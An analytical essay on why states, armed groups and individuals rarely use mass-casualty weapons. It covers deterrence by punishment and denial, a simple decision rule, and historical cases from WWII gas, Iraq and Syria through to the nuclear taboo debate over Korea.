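# What Restrains States, Armed Groups and Individuals from Using Mass-Casualty Weapons

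## The weapons, the actors and the meaning of deterrence

Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons can kill or injure thousands of people in a single attack. Governments have built all three, and a far smaller number of armed groups, cults and individuals have tried to get them. Attacks on that scale have been rare. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018), a survey by researchers from START, an American terrorism research consortium, found no unequivocal attack with a weapon of mass destruction by a non-state actor.

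Researchers attribute the rare use of mass-casualty weapons to fear of retaliation, norms, doubts about whether the weapons achieve anything, the risk that investigators will identify the attacker, dependence on supporters, or the difficulty of carrying out an attack. Each of these restrains some actors more than others, because a head of government has a country to lose, while a man working alone may have decided that he has nothing to lose.

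### What counts as a mass-casualty weapon

Mass-casualty capability is the means to kill or injure at least thousands of people in one attack. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are the main candidates. Cyberattacks on vital infrastructure might also qualify, though they would kill indirectly, by cutting off what the infrastructure supplies.

The broader label CBRN covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons of any size, and many CBRN attacks are small. Poisoning a business rival with ricin, for example, is a CBRN attack. Ackerman and Jacome separate CBRN weapons from "weapons of mass destruction" in much the same way, except that their threshold also admits widespread social disruption and devastating economic damage. A radiological attack that emptied a business district but killed nobody could therefore meet their definition, though not one based on casualties.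 They count only nuclear weapons automatically; whether the others qualify depends on the amount used and on the nature and sophistication of the particular attack. They also insist that a harmful substance becomes a weapon only when it has a means of delivery. For groups without a state's resources, delivery is often a harder problem than getting the substance.

All this affects how large the threat looks. A University of Maryland database, which Ackerman and Jacome used, lists 517 cases up to 2016 in which non-state actors pursued CBRN weapons or tried to use them. (The text of their survey starts the count in 1990, but the heading of one table gives 1996.) Chemical agents figured in 400 cases, biological agents in 107, radiological in 55 and nuclear in 18, with some cases involving more than one. Ackerman and Jacome think that many of these people wanted mass casualties, but wanting them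 is far from being able to cause them, so 517 is not a count of near-catastrophes. Bale and Ackerman, reviewing the literature, complained that confusion over terms like "WMD" makes it hard to assess the threat adequately, and that policymakers sometimes exploit that confusion.

### Pursuing, possessing and using

An actor may never seek a weapon, may seek one and fail, or may have one and not use it. The restraints differ in each case. Expense, lack of interest and the availability of easier methods keep most actors from starting. Technical difficulty, guards and police stop most of those who start. Once an actor has a usable weapon, the remaining restraints are fear of the consequences, doubt about the weapon's usefulness, and the norm of non-use, a shared expectation that nobody will use such a weapon, regardless of the threat of retaliation. A nuclear-armed government has already overcome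 the technical obstacles, so they cannot explain its restraint.

Most terrorists stop much earlier. In Ackerman's model, a group must become aware of a technology, decide to pursue it, and then succeed in acquiring it. Few groups complete all three steps. He and Jacome write that most terrorists are conservative most of the time and imitate the weapons and tactics of others, and that only a minority has ever pursued unconventional means.

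States also gain more than clandestine groups do from possessing these weapons without using them. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, argued that the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve. A government with a known arsenal draws on that power every day without firing anything. A clandestine group can't threaten anyone with a weapon nobody knows about, and announcing the weapon invites a raid, though the group might gain standing among its rivals. A group that acquired such a weapon would therefore probably be under more pressure to use it than a state is, but there are too few cases to check.

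### The actors

States have money, laboratories and in some cases stockpiles. They also have known territory that a victim can strike in retaliation, which terrorists usually lack. Their leaders decide whether to use the weapons, and those leaders may fear losing office or their lives more than they fear losing the country's cities.

Armed groups with political aims fight for territory, for control of a government, or for a new political or religious order. They depend on a constituency for support, money or shelter. Criminal groups want profit, and Ackerman and Jacome expect most to see none in helping terrorists acquire these weapons. They allow for exceptions when a gang shares an ideology or family ties with terrorists, has become partly terrorist itself, or is tricked into helping.

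Apocalyptic cults believe that the existing world is about to end, and some want to hasten its end. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Skilled insiders work with dangerous materials for a living. Ackerman and Jacome's example is Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who, by their account, posted the anthrax letters of 2001. The letters killed five people and made 17 gravely ill, and investigators took about five years to suspect him. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial. Other lone individuals have no organisation and usually no such access, but they have the advantage that few people know enough to give them away.

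These categories overlap, because "lone actor" describes how someone is organised and very little about what that person wants. In the Maryland database, religious extremists account for 31 percent of incidents, ethno-nationalists for 22 percent, and individuals or small cells with idiosyncratic motives for 11 percent, but the two larger figures include people who acted alone for a collective cause. Of the 38 cases recorded from 2012 onwards, 18 involved lone actors or autonomous cells, most of them with religious or ethno-nationalist motives. The data end in 2016, so they are a poor guide to the present mix.

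### Punishment and denial

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act. In a 1959 research monograph, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with losses after an attack, from deterrence by denial, which makes an attack look likely to fail or to require too many resources to be worth attempting. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, calls this perhaps the most significant distinction in the academic literature on nuclear deterrence.

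Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, recounts how Snyder compared deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment in the case of a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Denial meant forces able to stop an army from taking ground, and punishment meant nuclear retaliation. An invader can be fairly sure that troops in its path will fight, and can estimate its losses because much about conventional forces is public. Nuclear retaliation would do far more harm, but it is less likely to come, since the country carrying it out would have to expect the same in return, and the damage is hard to calculate beforehand. Snyder conceded that nobody could draw an absolutely sharp line between denial and punishment. Soldiers who block an invasion, for example, also punish the invader by killing its troops.

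Against a terrorist or a cult, denial includes guarded materials, competent police, protected buildings, vaccines and well-prepared hospitals. Vaccines and hospitals provide deterrence by resilience, a form of denial that makes an attack less worthwhile by limiting the harm. Snyder distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability. A locked vault does both, since it stops thieves who try to break in and discourages others from trying.

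### Why a threat has to be believed

In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling addressed the weak point of deterrence by punishment, which is that the threat may not be believed. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would launch missiles if the Soviet Union attacked France. A state that says it will retaliate may not do so, and even if it would, it may not be believed. The threat's effect depends on whether the person threatened believes it. If that person does, it need not matter much that carrying out the threat would also ruin the one who made it.

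For a threat to deter, the target must believe that the penalty will be carried out and that complying will avoid it. Schelling wrote that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies a promise not to shoot whoever stops. A person facing certain death either way has no reason to hold back, and an enemy who thinks an attack on him is coming regardless has, if anything, a reason to strike first. Coercion also requires a target with something to lose and an outcome that both sides prefer to mutual injury.

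In *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, Morgan (2011) saw that last condition as the problem in deterring terrorists. He argued that many of them have no accumulated assets at risk, do not fear death, and want retaliation because they expect it to spread hatred of their enemy. He thought threats were more promising against those who supply the money, materials or transport. His description fits suicidal extremists well, but is less accurate for an armed group that governs a town or lives on donations.

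Schelling also distinguished deterrence from compellence, which is using threats to make someone do something. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, a clear statement of how much is enough, and a believable promise that more demands will not follow. Compelling a government to hand over its weapons is therefore harder than deterring it from using them.

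### A rule for when an actor attacks

A simple rule holds most of this together. An actor attacks when

pB − aL − c > V

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and B is what success is worth to the actor. The chance that someone identifies and punishes the actor is a, and L is the loss if that happens. The actor gives up c by trying, whatever the outcome. V is the value of the actor's best alternative, such as a conventional bombing, a negotiation or doing nothing. Every term is the actor's own estimate, which may be wrong.

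Punishment works through a and L. Attribution raises a. It means identifying, with enough confidence to act, who carried out or supplied an attack. Denial lowers p or raises c, and resilience lowers B. Blowback, which is harm from the weapon to its user or to people the user cares about, belongs mostly under c because it can occur even if nobody identifies the attacker.

The numbers in this table are invented, and V is zero throughout.

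| Case | p | B | a | L | c | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure regime | 0.5 | 100 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 10 | −860 |
| Regime that expects to fall anyway | 0.5 | 100 | 0.9 | 20 | 10 | +22 |
| The same falling regime, facing better defences | 0.05 | 100 | 0.9 | 20 | 10 | −23 |

For the secure regime, the expected gain is 50, the expected punishment 900 and the cost 10, so it does not attack, and would not even if success were certain. Only anonymity could easily change its decision. With these figures, an attack becomes worthwhile once the chance of identification and punishment drops below 4 percent.

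The second regime expects to lose nearly everything whatever it does, so L, the *extra* loss from punishment, is only 20. The sum becomes 50 − 18 − 10 = 22, so the regime expects to gain by attacking. Threatening a harsher punishment does little if the leaders already expect to lose power and their lives. Denial can still deter them, because cutting the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the expected gain from 50 to 5. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.28.

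Schelling's point about assurance enters through V. Suppose the secure regime becomes convinced that its enemies will destroy it with the same 0.9 probability even if it doesn't attack. Doing nothing is then worth −900 and attacking is worth −860, so attacking is the less bad option. The threat no longer deters the regime, even though it is as severe and believable as before.

Denial also has limits. If an actor values success at 1,000 instead of 100, the expected payoff returns to +22 even with p at 0.05. Morgan called the strength of an opponent's motivation a crucial but often neglected variable, and a cult that thinks it is saving the world may set B very high. If the actor welcomes retaliation, L becomes negative and the threat of retaliation becomes an incentive to attack.

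Yamashita reproduces another version of the rule, from the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed when the chance of retaliation multiplied by the attacker's costs and damage exceeds the chance of no retaliation multiplied by the benefit. In George's version, an attacker gains only if nobody retaliates. This suits a contested invasion better than a covert attack, where someone might kill thousands and be in prison a year later. Keeping p and a separate allows for an attacker who both succeeds and is punished. Neither version describes how people think. Leaders misjudge odds, members of a group disagree, and someone who believes God has commanded or forbidden an attack may not be weighing costs and benefits.

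### Explaining attacks that did not happen

When deterrence works, the act it was meant to prevent does not happen, so there is nothing to count. Schelling illustrated this with prisons. If prisons are meant to confine criminals, their success is measured by how many they hold, but if they are meant to deter crime, it is measured by how few people have to be locked up. An empty prison could equally mean that there were no criminals in the first place.

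There are at least four possible explanations when an attack does not happen. The actor may have held back for fear of punishment or failure, had no interest in attacking, been stopped by police or intelligence services, or lacked the ability to attack. Outside observers can mistake this inability for restraint. A 2017 entry in INSS's *Publications*, the catalogue of a US defence research institute, reports no consensus among experts on why terrorists have not carried out a nuclear attack.

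Incapacity and denial are especially easy to confuse because both result from difficulty. A group that tries for years and fails has not been deterred, whereas one that never starts because the task looks too hard has been, even if it overestimated the difficulty. The distinction matters because such estimates can change suddenly. Ackerman and Jacome warn that one successful attack, even a lucky one, could encourage others by showing that it can be done. The weapon would be no easier to make, but observers would raise their estimates of p.

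Captured records are probably the best evidence of why a state or group did not use a mass-casualty weapon. Minutes, budgets and letters not meant for outsiders can show whether leaders argued about retaliation, worried about their supporters, or spent money on equipment that never worked. But captured records over-represent groups that kept files and lost them, and a group that never considered such a weapon will have left no record of it. Interviews can reveal motives that nobody wrote down, but a prisoner has reasons to claim that he was never interested, and a former official may prefer citing deterrence to admitting technical failure.

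Cancelled plots are better evidence about restraint than plots that police stopped, because the plotters were interested in attacking and at least thought they had the means. The timing of a cancellation can also suggest the reason for it. Leaders who called off an attack just after a warning may have feared punishment, while those who did so after a failed test may have found the attack too difficult. Even then, several reasons may have contributed, as in the long debate over why Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the American-led coalition in 1991.

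Where no documents are available, analysts compare actors. Ackerman and Jacome judged in 2018 that Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite militia, was far better placed than any Sunni jihadist group to carry out such an attack because of its resources and Iranian technical help, but that it had no current motive to carry one out against the West. Islamic State had the motive but lacked the capability. Neither carried out such an attack, but for different reasons. An actor can also be both unable and afraid. A group that never came close to a working weapon never had to decide whether it feared the consequences of using one, so its history reveals little about what it would do if such weapons became easier to make.

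## How the threat of retaliation restrains governments

Governments are easier to threaten than anyone else who might use these weapons. They have territory that a victim can strike, including military bases and the ports and power stations their economies depend on, and their leaders fear for their lives and their office. DFI International's *Non-Nuclear Strategic Deterrence of State and Non-State Adversaries* (2001), a study for the Pentagon by an American consultancy, adds that a state has a formal leadership, so others can hold the regime responsible for what its soldiers do.

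It is less clear what to threaten. Destroying military bases weakens the attacker, but a determined ruler may accept the loss, and one who expects to lose his missiles has a reason to fire them first. Cutting off a country's electricity and fuel hurts civilians who may have had no say in the attack. Conquest would frighten most rulers, but DFI International, writing less than 18 months before the United States invaded Iraq, thought it a poor threat because few would believe that the country would take on such a long and costly occupation. The consultants preferred to threaten what the rulers themselves valued, such as their homes, money, elite troops and secret police. They admitted that this approach was unproven and that it can be hard to find out what a particular regime values most.

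### From a threat to a decision

DFI International described deterrence as a chain. The state making the threat needs the means and the will to carry it out, and a way to communicate it. Those who receive the threat interpret it through their country's military traditions, their past dealings with the threatening state and the workings of their own regime. They judge that state's strength and resolve, then decide whether the possible gains from attacking outweigh the risks.

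Deterrence can fail at any of these steps. The victim may be unable or unwilling to retaliate. A nuclear-armed government might well use its weapons after an attack that killed a hundred thousand people, but few would expect it to do so after a gas attack that killed fifty. DFI International called this a threshold and worried that an adversary could attack below it without fearing nuclear retaliation. Threats also sometimes fail to reach the ruler they are meant for, especially in dictatorships, where the official who has to deliver them may fear his ruler more than the enemy.

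A leader may attack even after receiving and believing a threat of retaliation. DFI International doubted the assumption, common in American policy, that adversaries plan for the worst case, since some leaders may think mostly about what they stand to gain. In his conference summary at the front of Cain's *Deterrence in the Twenty-first Century* (2010), Adam Lowther adds that leaders choose badly because of stress, fear, exhaustion and poor information. A leader who expects to lose everything anyway has no further punishment to fear, as the decision rule in the previous section showed.

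### Gas in Ethiopia, China and Europe

Italy and Japan both used gas against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. Italian aircraft attacked Ethiopian soldiers and civilians with mustard gas from December 1935, although Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty that banned the use of gas in war. Ethiopia had no gas and hardly any aircraft. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion but left out oil, and nobody threatened to retaliate on Ethiopia's behalf. Japan used gas in China between 1937 and 1945, well over a thousand times by Chinese counts, and China could not retaliate on a comparable scale.

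In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned Japan that the United States would retaliate in kind if it kept gassing the Chinese. Japan almost never used gas against American troops, but reports of its use in China continued. The Japanese may have doubted that the United States would start a gas war over attacks on another country, much as the French in Schelling's account doubted that it would launch missiles for France.

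All this could also be explained without retaliation. Gas works best against people without masks or training, and an army too poor to buy masks is usually also too poor to have its own gas. Italy and Japan may simply have used gas where it was effective. Their victims were defenceless against gas and also unable to retaliate with it, so these two cases don't show which explanation is right.

In Europe, both sides had gas and gas masks. Churchill publicly threatened to retaliate if Germany used gas, and in May 1942 he extended the threat to cover a German gas attack on the Soviet Union. But he was also willing to consider using it first. In 1940 the British prepared to use gas against a German landing, and in July 1944 he asked his military chiefs to study using it against German cities. They advised against it. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, an article on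 the History channel's website, is therefore too generous in describing Churchill as always ready to use chemical weapons, but only if the enemy used them first.

Germany had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked. Its chemists had discovered tabun and sarin, which are far more lethal than mustard gas, and by the end of the war it had about 7,000 tons of shells and bombs filled with tabun. The best evidence about why Hitler did not use them comes from a conference at his headquarters in East Prussia. Otto Ambros, a chemist at the company IG Farben, told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that he flew there on 15 May 1943 to discuss chemical weapons with Hitler, the armaments minister Albert Speer, and representatives of the General Staff.

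HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie*, a 2011 article from *World War II* magazine, recounts the exchange between Ambros and Hitler, partly from Speer's memoirs. Ambros first warned against mustard gas because the Allies could make much more of it. Hitler answered that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros said he had reason to think other countries knew about it too, since these substances had appeared in patents. He told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that he also warned Hitler that if Germany used them, its enemies would soon be able to copy them and produce much larger quantities. Hitler walked out, and Germany did not use its nerve agents.

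Ambros was wrong about the Allies. Frank Dinan, an American chemistry professor whom HistoryNet interviewed, searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. The German patent was secret, and Dinan says the Allies knew nothing about the substance. He suspects that Ambros lied to Hitler on purpose and that Speer, who opposed gas warfare, had brought him along to do it. This is possible, but Dinan's evidence that Ambros was mistaken is much stronger than his evidence that Ambros lied. At his trial, Ambros testified that Goebbels, Bormann and Ley favoured using gas, and that he and Speer resisted a second attempt in August 1944. His testimony doesn't settle the matter, because as a defendant he had a strong motive to present himself as having prevented a gas war.

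Whether or not Ambros lied, Hitler heard that the enemy could retaliate, and this may have restrained him even though part of what he heard was false. The part about mustard gas was true. HistoryNet's claim that the Allies could not have retaliated in kind holds only for nerve agents. University of Texas' *The Military Conflict* notes that the Allies had chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas, and that by 1943 they also had bombers that could reach German cities.

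The same University of Texas page lists other explanations. One is that a British gas attack in 1918 temporarily blinded Hitler and put him in hospital for weeks. This seems weak, since his government gassed huge numbers of people in its extermination camps, where the victims could not retaliate. Hermann Göring gave another explanation at Nuremberg, saying that the German army depended on horses to move its supplies and that no gas mask would fit a horse. A third is concern about contaminating land for years, as had happened in parts of France.

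Unreadiness and fear of retaliation probably both mattered, with fear mattering more as the war went on. Göring's explanation deserves more weight than it first seems to, because an army that moves by horse is badly prepared for a gas war, whoever starts it. Gas also suited the German way of fighting poorly in the early years, because advancing troops would have had to cross ground they had just contaminated. The strongest sceptical reading is therefore that neither side was ready for gas warfare or wanted it, and that threats changed very little, but this explains 1940 better than 1944. Once Germany was on the defensive, contaminated ground would have slowed its enemies, and the crowded beaches of Normandy offered an obvious target. By then Germany was also much more exposed to retaliation from the air.

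### Iraq, 1980 to 1991

Iraq used gas extensively in its war with Iran between 1980 and 1988, first to stop Iranian breakthroughs and later to prepare its own attacks. By the end of the war, using gas had become so routine that divisional commanders could order it themselves. In March 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing about 5,000 people and injuring 10,000, according to DFI International. Iran could not retaliate on anything like the same scale, the Kurds had no means of retaliating, and no outside government punished Iraq.

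Less than three years later, an American-led coalition came to expel Iraq from Kuwait. Iraq still had large chemical stockpiles, but the missiles it fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia carried conventional warheads. For years, the usual explanation for this restraint was a warning that US Secretary of State James Baker gave Iraqi Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz in Geneva on 9 January 1991. Foreign Policy's *New information reveals why Saddam Hussein never used chemical weapons* (2013), by Benjamin Buch and Scott Sagan, describes the exchange. Baker said that Americans would demand vengeance for a chemical or biological attack and had the means to exact it, and that the war's aim would then become removing the Iraqi regime. He brought a letter in which President Bush threatened "a terrible price" for using such weapons or destroying Kuwait's oil fields.

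The warning was about as clear as such warnings get, but Buch and Sagan found problems with nearly every later step needed for it to deter Iraq. Aziz refused to take the letter to Saddam Hussein. After his capture, Saddam told interrogators he had not known that Baker's threats concerned chemical weapons. Baker had also threatened regime change earlier if Iraq did not leave Kuwait, so not using chemical weapons offered no obvious protection. Iraqi forces then set fire to the oil fields, which Bush had expressly warned against.

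The burning of the oil fields is weaker evidence than it looks, because Saddam could have expected a much harsher response to gassing Riyadh than to burning oil. It is easier to believe that the message was not delivered. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), a summary of talks by three researchers on Saddam's Iraq, describes a government in which hardly anyone dared to give the leader bad news. Kevin Woods, one of the three, said that Saddam demanded raw intelligence without analysis and so became his own analyst, often with terrible results. According to Amatzia Baram, another speaker, Saddam told his leadership council about the invasion of Kuwait only four hours before the troops crossed the border.

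David Palkki, who helped run an American archive of captured Iraqi records, used those records to test three explanations for why Saddam Hussein did not use chemical or biological weapons against the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The first was fear of American nuclear retaliation. Saddam took the possibility of a nuclear strike seriously, and his government rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad and dispersed the Republican Guard, but he thought a strike might come whether or not he used gas. The second was fear of regime change, but Saddam had believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to overthrow him. The third was technical difficulty, but Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, told Saddam in January 1991 that the chemical and biological weapons were ready. Palkki concluded that even together the three explanations did not fully account for Saddam's decision.

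His case against the third explanation has a weakness. If officials survived by telling Saddam what he wanted to hear, Kamel's assurance that everything was ready is poor evidence that it was. Saddam also falsely told his advisers that the arsenal had become 200 times more powerful than in the war with Iran. Other analysts have pointed to broken communications, collapsing supply lines and unreliable munitions. Federation of American Scientists researchers accepted that such problems could explain why Iraq did not use gas on the battlefield, where coalition troops found no sign that chemical weapons had arrived. But they argued that these problems could not explain why Iraq fired no missiles with chemical warheads. Iraq had the warheads, and its missiles were reaching cities far from its own troops, so they concluded that only the threat of retaliation could explain the restraint.

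Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He used the captured records to study why Iraq had not fired such weapons at Israel, and found that American and Israeli deterrence had played only a minimal role. But Palkki, who used the same kind of records, thought that deterrence had succeeded, though for a variety of reasons and not because of any single policy.

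In a recording from January 1991, Saddam tells Kamel and his air force commander to make sure that the chemical and germ warheads are available to those who will use them. He names Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities" as targets, but says he will use the weapons only if he is forced to. Foreign Policy's article places the conversation a few days after Baker's warning and treats it as evidence that the warning had little effect. Other researchers have dated it anywhere from 2 January to the second week of the month. If the earliest date is right, the conversation took place a week before Baker and Aziz met, so it can't show how Saddam reacted to the warning. Saddam could also have prepared the weapons for an emergency without being willing to use them first.

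In a recording from July 1984, Saddam Hussein told colleagues that a special weapon loses its value once it has been used, and that threatening an enemy with it can achieve more than dropping it on him. During the 1991 Gulf War he kept his chemical weapons in reserve to deter an American or Israeli nuclear attack and to keep the coalition out of Baghdad. When the coalition stopped after liberating Kuwait, Iraqi leaders concluded that the weapons had worked. They may have been wrong, since the coalition had formed to free Kuwait and had many other reasons not to occupy Iraq.

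On this account, Baker's particular words had little influence, but the fear of retaliation still mattered. Saddam thought his gas protected him only as long as he didn't use it, because using it would have given his enemies a reason to do what he most feared. He seems to have worked this out without Baker's help. The strongest sceptical reading is that he never reached the situation in which he intended to use the weapons, so neither American threats nor his own caution was really tested.

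### Syria, from 2013

In August 2012 President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line. Deterrence had failed by 21 August 2013, when rockets carrying sarin struck the rebel-held Damascus suburbs of Ghouta. The American government estimated 1,429 deaths and the British at least 350. Médecins Sans Frontières reported 355 deaths among about 3,600 patients at three hospitals it supported. Even if the lower death counts are right, the number of injured makes this a mass-casualty attack. UN inspectors confirmed that the weapon was sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired it. Western governments blamed President Bashar al-Assad's forces, but Assad and his ally Russia denied the accusation.

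Assad had some reason to doubt the threat. In June 2013 the United States announced that his forces had used sarin on a small scale, but it responded with more help for the rebels and no military strike. He could only guess how large an attack would have to be to provoke a strike.

The 2013 chemical attack on Ghouta was large enough that Obama prepared to bomb Syria, but he then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. Russia proposed that Syria avoid the strikes by giving up its chemical weapons, and Assad accepted. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of this declared stockpile left the country in June 2014, and in January 2016 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, announced that all of it had been destroyed.

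In Schelling's terms this was compellence, and it achieved more than deterrence had. It is harder to say how much of this was due to the threat of bombing. Assad agreed just as the threat was losing credibility in Washington, and the deal helped him by making him a necessary partner in his own country's disarmament and by pleasing Russia, whose support he needed.

Assad also did not give up all of his chemical weapons. In December 2013, Foreign Policy warned that he might keep a hidden reserve as insurance, since the United States had helped overthrow governments in Iraq and Libya after they had disarmed. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the United States responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW later held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack. In April 2018,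 chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, and American, British and French forces struck three sites. The OPCW's investigators concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine. By then, international investigators had attributed nine chemical attacks to government forces. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, applied a looser standard and counted 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019. It attributed nearly all of them to the government, and about 90% took place after Ghouta.

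Chemical attacks in Syria continued despite the threat of retaliation, but none after Ghouta came close to its death toll, and most used chlorine, which usually kills far fewer people than sarin. Assad may have learned roughly what would provoke retaliation and usually avoided it. If so, the threat did little to protect people in Khan Shaykhun or Douma but may have prevented another attack as deadly as Ghouta. Another possible explanation is that Assad had less use for an attack on that scale from late 2015, when he had the Russian air force on his side and was winning. Both explanations could be true, and they are hard to separate because the military pressure on Assad eased over the same years in which the United States began to carry out its threats.

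Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024 as rebels took Damascus. The new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW, whose director-general visited in February 2025. Inspectors began work that year on a list of more than 100 suspected chemical weapons sites, several times as many as Assad's government had declared.

### When a regime expects to fall

In the January 1991 recording, Saddam also said that he would leave an order for a time when he was absent and his men could no longer hear him, and that somebody else would then tell them to attack their targets. Buch and Sagan read this as advance permission to use chemical and biological weapons if an American strike on Baghdad killed him or cut him off. After his capture, Saddam said that Iraq had not used the weapons in 1991 because its sovereignty had not been under threat, and that people would have called him stupid for using them without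 such a threat.

If Buch and Sagan are right, the threat to remove a regime is the most frightening one available, but also the most dangerous to carry out. It stops restraining a ruler once an army is on its way to his capital, and an attempt to kill him at the start of a war could set off the attack it was meant to prevent. This is a serious objection to DFI International's preference for threatening rulers personally, unless the rulers can be sure they will be targeted only if they use the weapons.

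The historical record is sparse but less alarming than the theory. The coalition never marched on Baghdad in 1991. American forces did in 2003, but by then, the Washington Institute's *Understanding Saddam* notes, Iraq no longer had militarily significant quantities of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam's intentions therefore went untested both times. Hitler is the clearest counterexample. In April 1945 he had thousands of tons of nerve-agent munitions, no hope of victory and no interest in surviving defeat, but he did not use them. Nobody has confirmed a chemical attack during the collapse of Assad's government either, although it is unclear what he could still have used, and his army disintegrated in less than two weeks.

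Hitler and Assad depended on other people to carry out an order to use chemical weapons, and those people could still have a future after the regime fell. Speer opposed using gas in 1944, and in 1945 he was planning for a Germany without Hitler. Before the 2003 invasion, President Bush publicly warned Iraqi officers that following orders would be no defence if they used weapons of mass destruction. Such a threat can still deter an officer when it no longer deters the dictator, provided the officer hears it and believes that refusing will save him.

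Dictators choose their subordinates with this in mind. Woods reported from interviews with senior Iraqi officers that Saddam picked commanders of the Special Republican Guard, which protected the regime from internal enemies, for family ties, stupidity and cowardice. Such officers might carry out a dead ruler's order without thinking, or they might run away. An offer of exile reduces the danger differently, by giving the ruler something to lose. Assad could flee to Moscow, which may partly explain why his government did not carry out another chemical attack like the one at Ghouta in its last days, but exile also put him out of reach of a Syrian court.

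## Norms, military usefulness and blowback

In December 1990, a few weeks before James Baker warned Iraq of American vengeance, President Bush decided that the United States would not answer an Iraqi gas attack with nuclear or chemical weapons. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) takes this from the memoirs of Bush's officials. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so fear of a nuclear reply can't explain the decision. Governments also hold back because they think a weapon is wrong or know that others do, because conventional weapons would work better, or because the weapon would harm their own side.

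### Taboo or tradition

Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that using them is wrong. She distinguishes it from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945, because otherwise the explanation would be circular. The belief constrains leaders who might want to use the bomb. It also leads officials to put nuclear weapons in a class of their own and to regard using them as something a civilised state doesn't do. This can make other ways of killing large numbers of people look acceptable by comparison. Tannenwald argues that the overall pattern of non-use makes no sense without the taboo, but she does not claim that it explains most cases.

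T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. His book *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) describes a tradition that nuclear states have followed because they agree that using the bomb would be catastrophic, including for the user's reputation. In *Taboo or tradition* (2010), he objected that a taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states write plans for using their weapons and have considered doing so in several crises. On his account, leaders deter themselves because they foresee the damage to their reputation. Such a tradition can change with circumstances, and Paul thought American, Russian, British and French policies were already widening the conditions for nuclear use.

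Records of private meetings are the best way to choose between these accounts. If only material factors mattered, officials would talk about targets, the number of bombs available and the danger of a wider war. If Paul is right, they would also talk about what allies and voters would think. Tannenwald also counts such talk as evidence of a taboo operating "instrumentally", but it fits Paul's tradition equally well. The records would favour a taboo over a tradition if they showed an official rejecting the bomb as wrong even where it would be useful, or refusing to let anyone study the option.

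### Korea and Vietnam

Neither North Korea nor China had nuclear weapons during the Korean War of 1950–53. The Soviet Union had tested one in 1949 but had little ability to strike the United States, and American leaders thought the Soviets would avoid a world war for the time being. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still advised against using the bomb. They had too few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and worried that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

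Other officers disagreed about the targets. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University told General MacArthur that there were many large targets, but that hardly any troops had trained for nuclear warfare. Tannenwald points out that officers tended to find suitable targets only if they wanted to use the bomb. She also suspects that Truman's dislike of the weapon had slowed preparations before the war. If so, the norm caused some of the practical obstacles, but it is hard to show how many.

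Public opinion was a separate worry. A State Department official warned in November 1950 that atomic bombs would affect world opinion far more than conventional bombs that did the same damage. Later that month Truman let slip at a press conference that atomic weapons were under consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Yet he saw the bomb as a last resort and did not rule it out. In April 1951 his government authorised General Ridgway to make an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

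Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, wanted to be free to use the atomic bomb. He told his advisers that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that world opinion made it impossible to use them for now. They said this in private, so they weren't bluffing to influence China. In May the National Security Council approved a contingency plan in which American forces would drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions with mustard gas and then attack them with atomic weapons. The plan was for the following year, but China agreed to acceptable terms within weeks. In Korea, the norm was closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo, because it increased the political damage that using the bomb would cause, but Eisenhower was apparently ready to accept that damage.

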